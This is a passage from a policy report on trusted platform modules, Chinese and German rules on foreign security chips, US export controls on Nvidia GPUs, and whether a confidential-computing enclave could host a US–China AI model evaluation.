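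The TPM's identity depends on an endorsement key that is unique to the chip. The maker certifies this key, and the owner normally can't replace it. A dishonest maker could keep a copy or certify a false key, as Intel could for an enclave.

A government buying TPMs for its own offices owns the computers, so unlike the parties to an enclave, it doesn't need to hide anything from their owner. It may still worry that the maker has put an undocumented function in the chip. A foreign software company that demands attestation can also refuse to serve any machine whose running value it doesn't accept, which gives it some control over what a ministry's computers run. And if a faulty update changes the running value, the TPM may withhold the keys to the ministry's own files.

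### The Chinese ban and its repeal

China's State Council, the central government, first regulated commercial cryptography in 1999. Commercial cryptography protects information that isn't a state secret, although the 1999 rules treated the technology itself as one (Conventus Law, 2019). People and organisations could use only approved products made in China, but foreign companies and individuals could apply for an exception (Covington, *China Enacts Encryption Law*, 2019). Article 13 of the rules barred everybody from selling foreign cryptographic products (quoted by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 2021).

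Taken literally, the rules would have banned Windows and most mobile phones. The regulator explained in March 2000 that they covered only products whose core function is encryption. In 2007 it began to count TPMs among these, according to ECIPE, a trade-policy think tank in Brussels. After that, neither foreign companies nor their Chinese subsidiaries could make or sell TPMs in China. The regulator, the State Cryptography Administration, answers to both the Communist Party's General Office and the State Council (Carnegie Endowment 2019).

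The ban may have had a gap. ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a set of conference slides, lists TPM chips among the products that need Chinese certification but says the rules don't affect software or firmware. The slides don't discuss the TPMs that Intel and AMD offer as firmware running inside their processors. If the exemption covered them, China banned separate foreign TPM chips but allowed the same functions inside foreign processors, where they are harder to inspect.

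The repeal came in stages. In September 2017 the State Council abolished the approvals that companies needed to make or sell cryptographic products, and those that foreign companies and individuals needed to use foreign ones. Inside Privacy's *China Revises Proposals on Regulation of Commercial Encryption* describes this as a shift from regulating companies to regulating products. That December, the State Cryptography Administration's notice No. 32 (2017) repealed the old rules on sale and use. But it still required approval for every product model before anyone could make or sell it, and the model had to use algorithms that the regulator recognised, so a foreign TPM with only Western algorithms would still have struggled to get approval.

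The Cryptography Law, in force since January 2020, went further. According to Inside Privacy's *China Enacts Encryption Law*, it removed most of the earlier limits on using foreign products, and Conventus Law adds that it promises foreign companies equal treatment. Carnegie Endowment (2021) regards the change as a considerable liberalisation, unusual at a time when China was promoting domestic technology in other areas. The State Council's revised *Regulations on the Administration of Commercial Cryptography* (2023), which replaced the 1999 text, contain no general ban on foreign products.

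Importers still need a licence for some hardware. The Ministry of Commerce's 2020 list has four categories: encrypted phones, encrypted fax machines, cryptographic machines and cards, and encrypted VPN devices (Inside Privacy, *China Publishes Lists and Rules Related to Import and Export*). A TPM could only fall into the third category, and only if cryptography were its main function and it encrypted at 10 gigabits per second or more. TPMs usually exchange data with the rest of the computer at tens of megabits per second, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A confidential GPU encrypts much faster, but cryptography isn't its main function. Nvidia's difficulties in China, including the 2025 dispute over alleged backdoors, therefore don't seem to come from this list.

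### What still binds some Chinese buyers

China no longer has a blanket ban on foreign TPMs, and 2021 press reports that they were illegal there were out of date. But other rules have much the same effect for some users.

| User in China | What the rules require | Can it use a foreign TPM? |
|---|---|---|
| Private person or ordinary company | No special approval; consumer products also need no import licence | Yes |
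| Operator of a network at security level 2, 3 or 4 | Cryptography that follows Chinese standards and has the regulator's approval | Perhaps, if the chip supports Chinese algorithms |
| Operator of critical infrastructure that must use commercial cryptography | Certified products, algorithms that the regulator has reviewed, a yearly assessment and sometimes a security review | Doubtful without Chinese algorithms and certification |
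| Anyone protecting state secrets | Special cryptography under strict state control | Almost certainly not for this purpose |

The requirements in the third row carry penalties. Under the 2023 regulations, an infrastructure operator that ignores an order to comply can be fined up to 1 million yuan. One that uses a product without a required security review can be fined up to ten times the purchase price. The *Provisions on the Use of Commercial Cryptography in Critical Information Infrastructure* (2025), which took effect in August 2025, also require each industry's authority to report every year on its sector's use of cryptography.

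None of these texts singles out foreign products, but such products can still fail the yearly assessment, according to Fu Guangrui, Zhou Qi and Tan Minghui, lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The main standard for the assessment requires algorithms that conform to Chinese national and industry standards, and foreign products often use others. The lawyers asked regulators and certification bodies anonymously, and were told that a product without the national algorithms might well fail. This is the lawyers' own account, and it leaves open the possibility that a foreign product could pass.

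Purchasing practice further limits the use of foreign modules in China. Most of the standards are optional on paper, and Article 24 of the *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2019) only encourages companies to adopt the recommended ones. But CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* says that "recommended" standards become compulsory in practice once government offices or state companies write them into purchasing requirements. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that China added "trusted modules" to its voluntary certification catalogue in 2022 and that all banks need certified products.

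### The Trusted Cryptography Module

China began developing a replacement before it shut out foreign TPMs. Lenovo introduced a security chip called Hengzhi in 2005. It did roughly what a TPM does but didn't follow the international standard, and by September 2006 nobody had published its specifications. At the end of 2007 the regulator issued a common specification for a Chinese chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM).

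*GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), the current version of one of China's TCM standards, defines the TCM as a hardware module that performs cryptographic operations and has protected storage. Like a TPM, it provides roots of trust for measuring software, storing keys and reporting the results. The main difference is that the TCM uses the Chinese national algorithms SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. State Cryptography Management's *Trusted computing* (2012) sets out the tests for whether a chip's interface complies. China kept developing the system after it relaxed the import rules, publishing *GM/T 0011-2023* (2023), which is also built on SM2. Chinese processors with TEEs use the same algorithms.

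China gained control because a Chinese company made the TCM and certified its keys. New algorithms alone don't make a chip more trustworthy to Beijing, because an American company could make a chip that signed with SM2 and still keep a copy of the chip's key.

The Trusted Computing Group later added support for China's algorithms. The older TPM 1.2 standard required RSA signatures and the SHA-1 hash and did not support Chinese alternatives. TPM 2.0, published in 2014, lets chipmakers choose from a longer list of algorithms that includes SM2, SM3 and SM4. It became an international standard, ISO/IEC 11889, in 2015. The group has assigned manufacturer numbers to several Chinese companies, including Nationz, Sinosun and Lenovo.

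For ordinary PCs, the standard makes the Chinese algorithms optional but still requires RSA, SHA-256, the American P-256 curve and AES. A chip for both markets has to support both sets. This compromise was easy because the algorithms are published and either side can check the mathematics. The standard still lets each buyer choose which makers' certificates to trust, so the compromise did not settle who should hold the keys.

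### Windows 8 and Windows 11 in China

In May 2014, China's central government purchasing centre barred Windows 8 from the computers it bought. There is little evidence that this was a rejection of the TPM, though people often cite it as one. The ban appeared without explanation in a notice about energy-saving computers. The state news agency Xinhua linked it to Microsoft ending support for Windows XP that April, which had left many government machines without security updates. Anyone else in China could still buy Windows 8.

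In 2017 Microsoft made a concession to the Chinese government by announcing a special edition of Windows 10 that let officials use their own encryption algorithms. Microsoft developed it with a state-owned electronics company. The government was evidently willing to consider an American operating system if it could replace the cryptography with its own.

Windows 11, released in 2021, required TPM 2.0. This was a problem for computers with older Chinese chips, including Hengzhi, because those chips don't follow the standard. Microsoft's published requirements let manufacturers ask permission to ship certain special-purpose and custom machines without an enabled TPM, but didn't mention China. Chinese manufacturers could also use a Chinese-made TPM 2.0 or turn on the firmware TPM in an Intel or AMD processor. The firmware TPM is cheap and convenient, but using it means relying on an American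 company for the root of trust again.

### Germany's key points of 2012

German politicians also worried about the TPM early. In 2003, members of the opposition Christian Democrats put formal questions to the federal government about the chip and about Palladium, a Microsoft project that would have relied on similar hardware (Deutscher Bundestag, *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“*, 2003). Nine years later the government set out conditions in its *Federal Government White Paper on Trusted Computing and Secure Boot* (2012), which the Interior Ministry published that November, according to the free-software campaign group FSFE (2012).

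The white paper favours the technology. It supports TPMs for government, industry and private users, and says that public offices should benefit from cheap mass-market chips. In return it asks for the following:

- Owners must have complete control of the security systems in their devices. They may delegate control to others, including the manufacturer, but only knowingly and by consent.
- The systems must be off when the device arrives. Owners must be able to turn them on, and off again later, without harming software that doesn't use them.
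- Nobody may force a public office to give even partial control to a party outside the public administration.
- The chip must have full documentation and no hidden functions, and other hardware must not be able to influence how it works.
- The TPM must have at least one certificate at level EAL4+ of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products.

For security-critical networks, the German government considered that only discrete TPMs, which are separate chips, met the certification requirement at the time. The Chinese position in the 2015 slides was the reverse, restricting discrete TPMs but not firmware TPMs. A separate chip is easier for a laboratory to test because it does little else, but it has to send keys across the circuit board. In 2021 a security company, the Dolos Group, read a laptop's disk-encryption key from that connection and decrypted the disk.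 A firmware TPM doesn't have this exposed connection, but it shares a chip with far more code.

The white paper explains EAL4+ as "resistant against moderate attack potential", so the certificate does not show that a module would withstand a rival state's laboratory, which has more than moderate attack potential. The conditions on hidden functions are stricter than anything in the Chinese rules, which forbid cryptography officials to demand a company's source code. But the white paper names only documentation and testing as ways to prove that a hidden function is absent.

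German demands had little immediate effect on manufacturers. In July 2013, FSFE's German coordinator, Kirschner, complained to the consumer-protection minister that the manufacturers had not responded at all (Kirschner, 2013).

### The Windows 8 leak

On 21 August 2013, Zeit Online published an article based on internal documents from the German Economics Ministry. According to Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013), the documents called this form of trusted computing "unacceptable for the federal administration and the operators of critical infrastructure". Trent (2013), in *Germany Has Its Own Snowden?*, accuses Zeit's reporter of going well beyond the documents by suggesting that China, which made TPM chips, and the US National Security Agency might both have a back door into Windows 8. Readers were ready to believe this because Edward Snowden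 had begun to reveal the agency's surveillance two months earlier.

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the government's technical authority, published a correction. According to a message on an FSFE (2013) mailing list that quotes the correction, the BSI said it was not warning the public, German companies or the federal administration against using Windows 8, though it did see some critical aspects.

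The office objected to Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 because it believed the combination meant a loss of control over the operating system and the hardware. It warned that a mistake by the hardware maker, Microsoft or the owner could stop a computer from working, perhaps permanently, and that outsiders could use the same mechanisms for sabotage. The office considered these risks unacceptable for the federal administration and other users. It wanted owners to choose deliberately whether to turn the system on, and to be able to turn it off later.

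The office did not claim to have found a backdoor or accuse the American government of anything. It had no fundamental security objection to Windows 8 or to trusted computing, according to a heise summary in CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2013). The office said the combination could make people safer if they can't or don't want to look after their own security and are content to trust the manufacturer.

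Many reports missed the distinction. Wolf Street's *German Gov. CONFIRMS* presented the correction as proof that important institutions should avoid Windows 8 for fear of the NSA. *Germany warns against Windows 8 security* (Saarinen, 2013) stated that the chips put devices under Microsoft's control. 3DCenter's *Trusted Computing ist ab 2015 Pflicht für neue PCs mit Windows 8.1* (2013) was more accurate, explaining that the concern was mainly about official computers.

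Microsoft defended turning TPM 2.0 on by default, the feature that conflicted most directly with the 2012 conditions. In a reply reposted in cyberinfocts' *Microsoft hits back at German security body over Windows 8 security claims* (2013), a spokesperson justified the default by saying that most users accept whatever settings they get. That argument is sensible for home computers, whose owners would rarely turn on a security chip themselves, but it doesn't address the needs of a ministry with its own security staff. Microsoft prevailed in the market, and since July 2016 it has required new Windows models to have TPM 2.0 enabled. The BSI later studied Windows 8's start-up protection in detail in *SUSIv8* (2014).

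### Infineon and the German health system

Germany had less reason to worry about foreign chips because it had its own supplier in Infineon, based near Munich and one of the world's main TPM makers. The white paper encouraged German industry to offer products that met its conditions. But a German-made TPM would not have resolved the BSI's complaint about who controls the computer after Windows takes over the chip.

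A domestic maker did not guarantee a sound chip either. In October 2017, researchers disclosed that a code library from the German company Infineon had been generating weak RSA keys for about five years, so that an attacker could calculate a private key from the public one. The flaw, called ROCA, affected TPMs and other products that had passed Common Criteria certification at a higher level than the white paper demanded. Nobody has shown that the flaw was deliberate, but the kind of examination Germany relied on did not catch it.

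Germany has since moved some very sensitive health data into enclaves. Gematik, the mostly state-owned company that sets the technical rules for digital health care, requires operators of the electronic patient record and the electronic prescription service to process data in an environment their own staff can't access. Suppliers have reportedly used Intel's SGX to meet this requirement, but it doesn't name Intel, and they may use other chips today.

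If the enclaves do run on Intel's chips, German health data depends on a root key that an American company controls. That would be a notable change from 2012, but little evidence of trust between rivals, because the United States is an ally and the enclaves protect patients from a curious administrator at a German data centre.

### What each country would want from an enclave

China replaced the foreign root of trust with its own, while Germany kept it but asked for control over switching it on and off. Their conditions for accepting a foreign chip compare as follows.

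| Condition | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who may make the chip | Only Chinese companies from 2007; now anyone, in principle | Anyone who meets the criteria |
| Algorithms | National ones for critical infrastructure, in practice | Any, with full documentation |
| Testing | State certification for critical infrastructure | Common Criteria EAL4+ |
| Owner's control | No comparable right | Complete, with the chip off at delivery |
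| Control from outside the country | State review of purchases that may affect national security | Not allowed in public administration without consent |

The German conditions would fit the worked case poorly because the US company owns the machine and, with complete control, could read the Chinese institute's questions. An enclave works only if the owner gives up some control and can't secretly take it back. The white paper allows an owner to delegate control by informed consent, and a treaty could count as consent. Its stricter rule for government computers suggests buying a separate machine that is not part of either government's network. Germany's concern about availability matters less here because a broken test machine would delay a test but wouldn't shut down a ministry.

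China's current rules might let an American chip into the country for this purpose, particularly if the machine also supported the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4. The parties write the agreed software, so they could encrypt the weights and questions with one country's algorithms and then again with the other's, and an attacker would have to break both. The chip's attestation signature would still use the maker's algorithm and key.

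The questions themselves are a more serious legal obstacle. Under Article 7 of the Cryptography Law (2019), two special classes of cryptography protect state secrets and are themselves state secrets. A Chinese institute's 500 unpublished questions about biological weapons could easily be classified. If they were, commercial cryptography would not be enough, even with Chinese algorithms, because the law reserves it for unclassified information. The institute could hardly put secret cryptography into software that the US company has to read line by line before releasing its weights. Beijing would have to declassify the questions for the test or make a legal exception for the enclave.

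## Export controls and China's access to confidential GPUs

Even if Chinese law allows an American chip into the country for a treaty machine, American law must also allow its export. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. China can still get a confidential GPU, because the US government has approved sales of the H200, which has the same confidential mode as the H100. However, the Chinese government has kept most of those chips out.

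Export controls don't directly affect the worked case, because the machine stays in an American data centre and no chip crosses a border. They would matter if the machine were placed in a third country or in China, perhaps so that American evaluators could test a Chinese model in return. They also affect the Chinese institute's preparations, because it would want to take sample chips apart and practise on a working machine long before it released any questions.

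### What China could lawfully buy

American rules now sort AI chips mainly by a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 or H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each time Washington changed the limits, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just inside them. The A800 and H800 complied by having slower links between chips. After Washington restricted those chips too in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which has a TPP of just under 2,400.

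| Period | Main AI chips China could lawfully buy | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | Nvidia A800 and H800; AMD's older MI100 | H800 probably; none known on the others |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | Nvidia H20; AMD MI308 | H20 probably; none known on the MI308 |
| April to July 2025 | Neither of these without a new licence | As above |
| July to December 2025 | H20 and MI308 again, under licence | As above |
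| January to December 2026 | Also Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X, case by case | H200 yes; none known on the MI325X |

The H800 and H20 are Hopper chips, so they probably have the confidential computing mode, although Nvidia could have disabled it in the versions for China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were still off limits to China in November 2026. The controls have never covered Nvidia's lower-end hardware, according to The Wire China. Chrapek and colleagues found no AMD accelerator among the widely available TEEs.

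Export controls mostly restrict GPU speed, but an enclave depends more on memory and attestation. Eight H200s hold 1,128 gigabytes, compared with 640 for eight H100s. If the protected region covers 90% of the H200s' memory, a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter just fits, with about 15 gigabytes left for everything else. Without Blackwell, China loses the encryption on the links between GPUs.

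### How many H200s arrived

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked for, according to figures released by a congressional committee. The orders were still marked "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (The Straits Times, 2026, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*).

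Deliveries were much smaller. None had been made by May, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). H200 sales to mainland China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達重返大陸AI晶片市場 賣出頭一批H200占資料中心營收不到1%*.

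Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, and in November Nvidia announced, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, so it can't be converted exactly into a number of chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, it would correspond to 80,000 chips. The true figure is probably in the tens of thousands, or around a tenth of what Washington approved.

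About 600,000 more H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so under that law the chips have already reached China, and only Beijing is keeping them from the mainland.

A verification enclave needs eight working GPUs, plus spares and samples. China has many times that number already.

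### Does the confidential mode work there?

The January 2026 rule attached several conditions to H200 sales to China. Shipments could not exceed half the quantity Nvidia shipped to American customers, buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. None of the reported conditions refers to confidential mode or attestation, so the rule apparently doesn't require Nvidia to disable either.

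A Hopper GPU signs its attestation report without contacting anyone, and a Chinese buyer can run the checking program, but the standard check also gets approved measurements and certificate status from Nvidia's servers. It is unclear from the reported licence terms and Nvidia's descriptions of its services whether those servers answer requests from buyers in China. A buyer could find out in an afternoon by switching on confidential-computing mode and checking a report. If the servers refused, the institute could fetch the approved measurements from another country, but it would still need its own rule for revocation.

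According to Nvidia's announcement, its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips can also produce attestation outside that service, as the H100 did in the 2024 OpenMined pilot.

The laboratory test may worry Beijing more than anything missing from the chip. The Commerce Department describes the test's purpose as verifying performance and security, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The chips are made in Taiwan but pass through the United States for testing, where a laboratory the buyer didn't choose handles them. An agency that wanted to tamper with a particular shipment would know where to find it. For a treaty machine, the two states could turn the test into an advantage by letting Chinese observers watch it and sealing the chips afterwards.

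### The summons of July 2025

China's objections to Nvidia became public soon after Washington reopened sales of the H20. The US government said on 14 July 2025 that it would lift its April restriction on the chip. Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and wanted 300,000 more from its manufacturer, according to Windows Central (2025). On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

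In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator claimed that "serious security issues" in Nvidia's chips had come to light. Its grounds were that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down chips was mature. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20 and hand over supporting documents. The statement did not identify a flaw in the H20 or name the experts.

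The first ground was accurate. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton and eight other lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms and location verification in advanced AI chips, as Vietnam Star reported. The bill had support from both parties but was still before Congress in December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The proposed requirement suggests that chips didn't yet have location verification in a form that satisfied the bill's sponsors.

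David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied in a post that the company's chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that criminals as well as governments could use a built-in weakness, and cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with government access built in. Security experts soon found ways to abuse it. This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia hasn't built one, and Windows Central's reporter remarked that a company with backdoors in its chips would say the same thing.

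Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. It is hard to judge how much of this was about security, because China also wants customers for its own chipmakers. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, President Trump gave this as Xi's reason for not agreeing to H200 purchases. Parts of the Chinese state have also kept buying from Nvidia's partners. The Wire China found that at least 23 of these partners in China had won contracts since 2022 with organisations that Washington has blacklisted for military ties. Some of the tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records don't show that every contract included Nvidia products.

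Beijing's motive matters a great deal for a treaty. If it mainly wants to protect its chipmakers, it could easily grant an exception for a few imported test machines, which would not hurt them. If it fears that Washington can access Nvidia's chips remotely, it would be especially unwilling to put one in a machine that holds China's secret test questions.

### How the location check uses attestation

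Nvidia has since built a way to estimate a chip's location. TRT World reported, while the feature was still unreleased, that it relies on the chip's confidential-computing functions and on the time messages take to travel to and from Nvidia's servers. The confidential-computing part is an ordinary attestation check of the GPU, which Nvidia runs through its own attestation service daily or on demand.

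Timing adds a limit on distance. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so

distance ≤ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

for a message that goes by fibre. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a fresh random number to a GPU that is supposed to be across the border in Malaysia, and the signed answer comes back in 5 milliseconds. The GPU is then at most 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and an answer from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Somebody could delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

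The signature ties the timing to one chip. Without it, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer on behalf of a GPU in Shanghai. Because the answer must be signed with the GPU's key, the computer in Malaysia would have to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait, which takes too long. The method fails if somebody extracts the key, because a computer anywhere could then use a copy to sign the answer.

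In the worked case, the Chinese institute relies on the same signed answer to a random number. One mechanism can therefore support both a treaty and the enforcement of export controls against one of the treaty's parties, and improving attestation for the treaty also improves it for enforcing the controls.

Attestation can still be separated from location tracking. The signature contains no location, and a machine with no network connection can't answer a timed challenge from Nvidia. But an attestation report identifies the chip, and Nvidia presumably knows which customer bought it, so a Chinese institute that used Nvidia's service would reveal which chips China has.

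Over the past year, Nvidia has made the connection much harder for Beijing to overlook. In December 2025 it described its GPU-tracking service as optional software that customers install themselves, which can read data from the GPUs but can't change their settings. On 30 November 2026 it made the software compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies, or "neoclouds", outside the United States. Nvidia will verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It estimates their locations from server data and message delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Three days after making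 the software compulsory, Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate that the company had developed the technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

None of this proves the regulator's claim about the H20. Unlike a hidden backdoor, Nvidia's monitoring program has public source code, and customers can see it running and, outside the neoclouds, decline to install it. However, the regulator also warned that Nvidia's technology could be used for American tracking, which happened within 16 months.

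### Smuggled chips

The location check exists because chips reach China without licences. Huang conceded to the Senate that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he said the company had never knowingly diverted any. American prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to smuggle servers worth billions of dollars, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

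China probably has access to some Blackwell chips too. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell hardware. The patterns can't show where the hardware was, and some of the training may have taken place abroad, where Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing power, including about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia.

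A smuggled GPU can sign attestation reports just as a legal one can. A Chinese laboratory could use it to study the confidential mode or practise attacks. But it would be useless as the treaty machine, because the US company would be unlikely to send its weights to a chip that its government considers illegally exported. Nvidia could also revoke the chip's certificate once a report revealed its identity.

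### Would a machine outside China avoid the problem?

On 19 November 2026, the US restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced AI chips in third countries. This may complicate hosting the machine in a neutral country, which otherwise seems a natural place for it. American law had previously placed few limits on such access, and BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions.

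Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An eight-GPU H200 server has about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1% of the limit, so a single test machine would not need a licence under this part of the rule.

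The machine's surroundings could change that, because BIS adds up the capacity within a data centre and across sites that share work over a network. If the machine were in a commercial data centre in Malaysia that already served large Chinese customers, it would count toward their total. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Putting the machine in a separate building with no network connection would be simpler.

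Most of the lawyers' summaries describe the covered customers as companies, which might leave out a state institute, but Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to entities in, or controlled from, the embargoed countries, which would include such an institute. The parties should assume the broader reading.

The choice of host country also affects whether a licence is needed. The rule requires one for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore might otherwise be an obvious host, since its AI safety institute has already used an enclave. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In the worked case, the US company could therefore send the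 machine to its own office in Singapore without a licence, but it would then also be the host. The rule does not require a licence for chips merely because they are sent to Switzerland.

Nvidia's tracking requirement could be an obstacle even where no licence is needed. A neocloud outside the United States that hosted the machine would have to install software that sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia, but a secure enclave should have no outside connection. The requirement presumably would not apply to a building run by the two governments.

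Moving the machine abroad avoids most of the export rules at this scale, but its chip would still carry a key certified by an American company.

### What a licence exception would need

If the machine has to be in China, or contain Blackwell chips there, the parties would need either an ordinary licence or a licence exception, which is a standing permission written into the export rules. An existing exception, GOV, covers equipment for nuclear safeguards and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It wasn't written for AI chips, but it shows that the United States can exempt equipment to make a treaty work.

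An exception for an enclave would have to settle at least these points:

- Who receives the machine. The Academy of Military Medical Sciences, a likely source of Chinese expertise on biological weapons, has been on the Commerce Department's blacklist since 2021. A joint treaty office would be an easier recipient to approve than a Chinese institute.
- How many chips it covers. The two states might buy 100 servers and choose one by lot, as a defence against tampering. With eight H200s each, that is 800 chips, which would exceed the 12,000,000 TPP limit if all of them ran for a Chinese customer. The exception should count only the machine in use and require both sides to guard or return the others.
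- What technical information may go with them. The controls cover related software and technology as well as chips. To trust the GPU, China would want its firmware source code and perhaps its layout, and Washington may guard those more closely than the finished product.
- Whether the machine must report its location. If the Chip Security Act passes, an isolated enclave might be unable to comply. Inspectors could check its location in person.
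- What happens afterwards. The exception could require both sides to watch the destruction of the GPUs, once neither needs them as evidence.

The permission also has to last. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, agreed in July to let sales resume, allowed sales of the H200 in January 2026 and tightened the rules on overseas data centres in November. The November change took effect the day it was published, before public comment. A similar change could break an agreement that depends on replacement parts or firmware updates, so the parties should have everything they need in joint custody before the first test.

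The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review chip exports as it does arms sales, and would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026)). It would also write the security conditions for the H200 into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). If the bill became law without an exemption for treaty equipment, the Commerce Department could not override it by creating its own.

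China would also have to make an exception, because an American licence doesn't get a chip through Chinese customs. The cyberspace regulator would probably repeat its 2025 demand for an explanation of the chip's security risks, with supporting documents. Nvidia could answer more fully this time only if Washington let it share the design.

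## China's own enclaves and whether the United States could accept them

If Nvidia's chips can't clear Chinese customs, the two states could consider a machine with Chinese chips. The Chinese company Hygon sells server processors with a built-in TEE. Huawei offers one on its Kunpeng processors and has a prototype for its Ascend AI accelerators. Ant Group, the company behind Alipay, helped design HyperEnclave, a TEE that runs on other companies' processors. Penglai is a university-designed TEE for RISC-V, a processor instruction set that anyone can use for free.

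| Design | Who holds the root key | Does it cover an AI accelerator? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon CSV | Hygon | Attestation for Hygon's own accelerator; memory protection unclear | Product |
| Kunpeng confidential virtual machines | Presumably Huawei | Apparently not | Product |
| Huawei Cloud QingTian | Huawei Cloud, which is also the host | Apparently not | Cloud service |
| Ascend-CC | Huawei | Yes, a single chip | Prototype |
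| Penglai | Whoever builds the chip | Only in a research extension | Prototype |
| HyperEnclave | The TPM's maker | No | In commercial use on AMD servers |

### Hygon and the AMD licence

In 2016 AMD licensed the design of its first Zen processors for sale in China, through joint ventures whose investors included the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China wanted a domestic processor and AMD needed the cash, according to *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (Cutress and Wilson, 2020). Hygon's first chip came out in 2018 and was so close to AMD's that Linux needed fewer than 200 new lines of code to support it. The licence covered only that first generation, and in June 2019 the US Commerce Department put the venture on the Entity List, its export blacklist, so Hygon's later improvements are presumably its own work.

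Hygon's TEE is called China Secure Virtualization (CSV), and Jiang's *HYGON Secure Virtualization* describes three generations of it. The first encrypts each virtual machine's memory under a separate key, which a secure processor inside the chip manages. CSV2 also encrypts the processor's registers. These two generations closely follow SEV and SEV-ES, AMD's technologies before SEV-SNP. A Chinese set-up guide, *基于runtime-attestation使用机密容器*, tells owners of a Hygon server to turn CSV on with a Linux option named after AMD.

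CSV3 differs from AMD's design. A dedicated circuit blocks all outside access to a virtual machine's private memory, and only the secure processor can configure that circuit. The secure processor also manages the tables that map the machine's memory, whereas AMD lets the host's software manage them, subject to hardware checks. The design looks sound as described, but Jiang works for Hygon, and the software is recent. In *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest*, a Hygon developer, wojiaohanliyang (2024), was still asking in December 2024 for one Chinese version of Linux to support CSV3 attestation.

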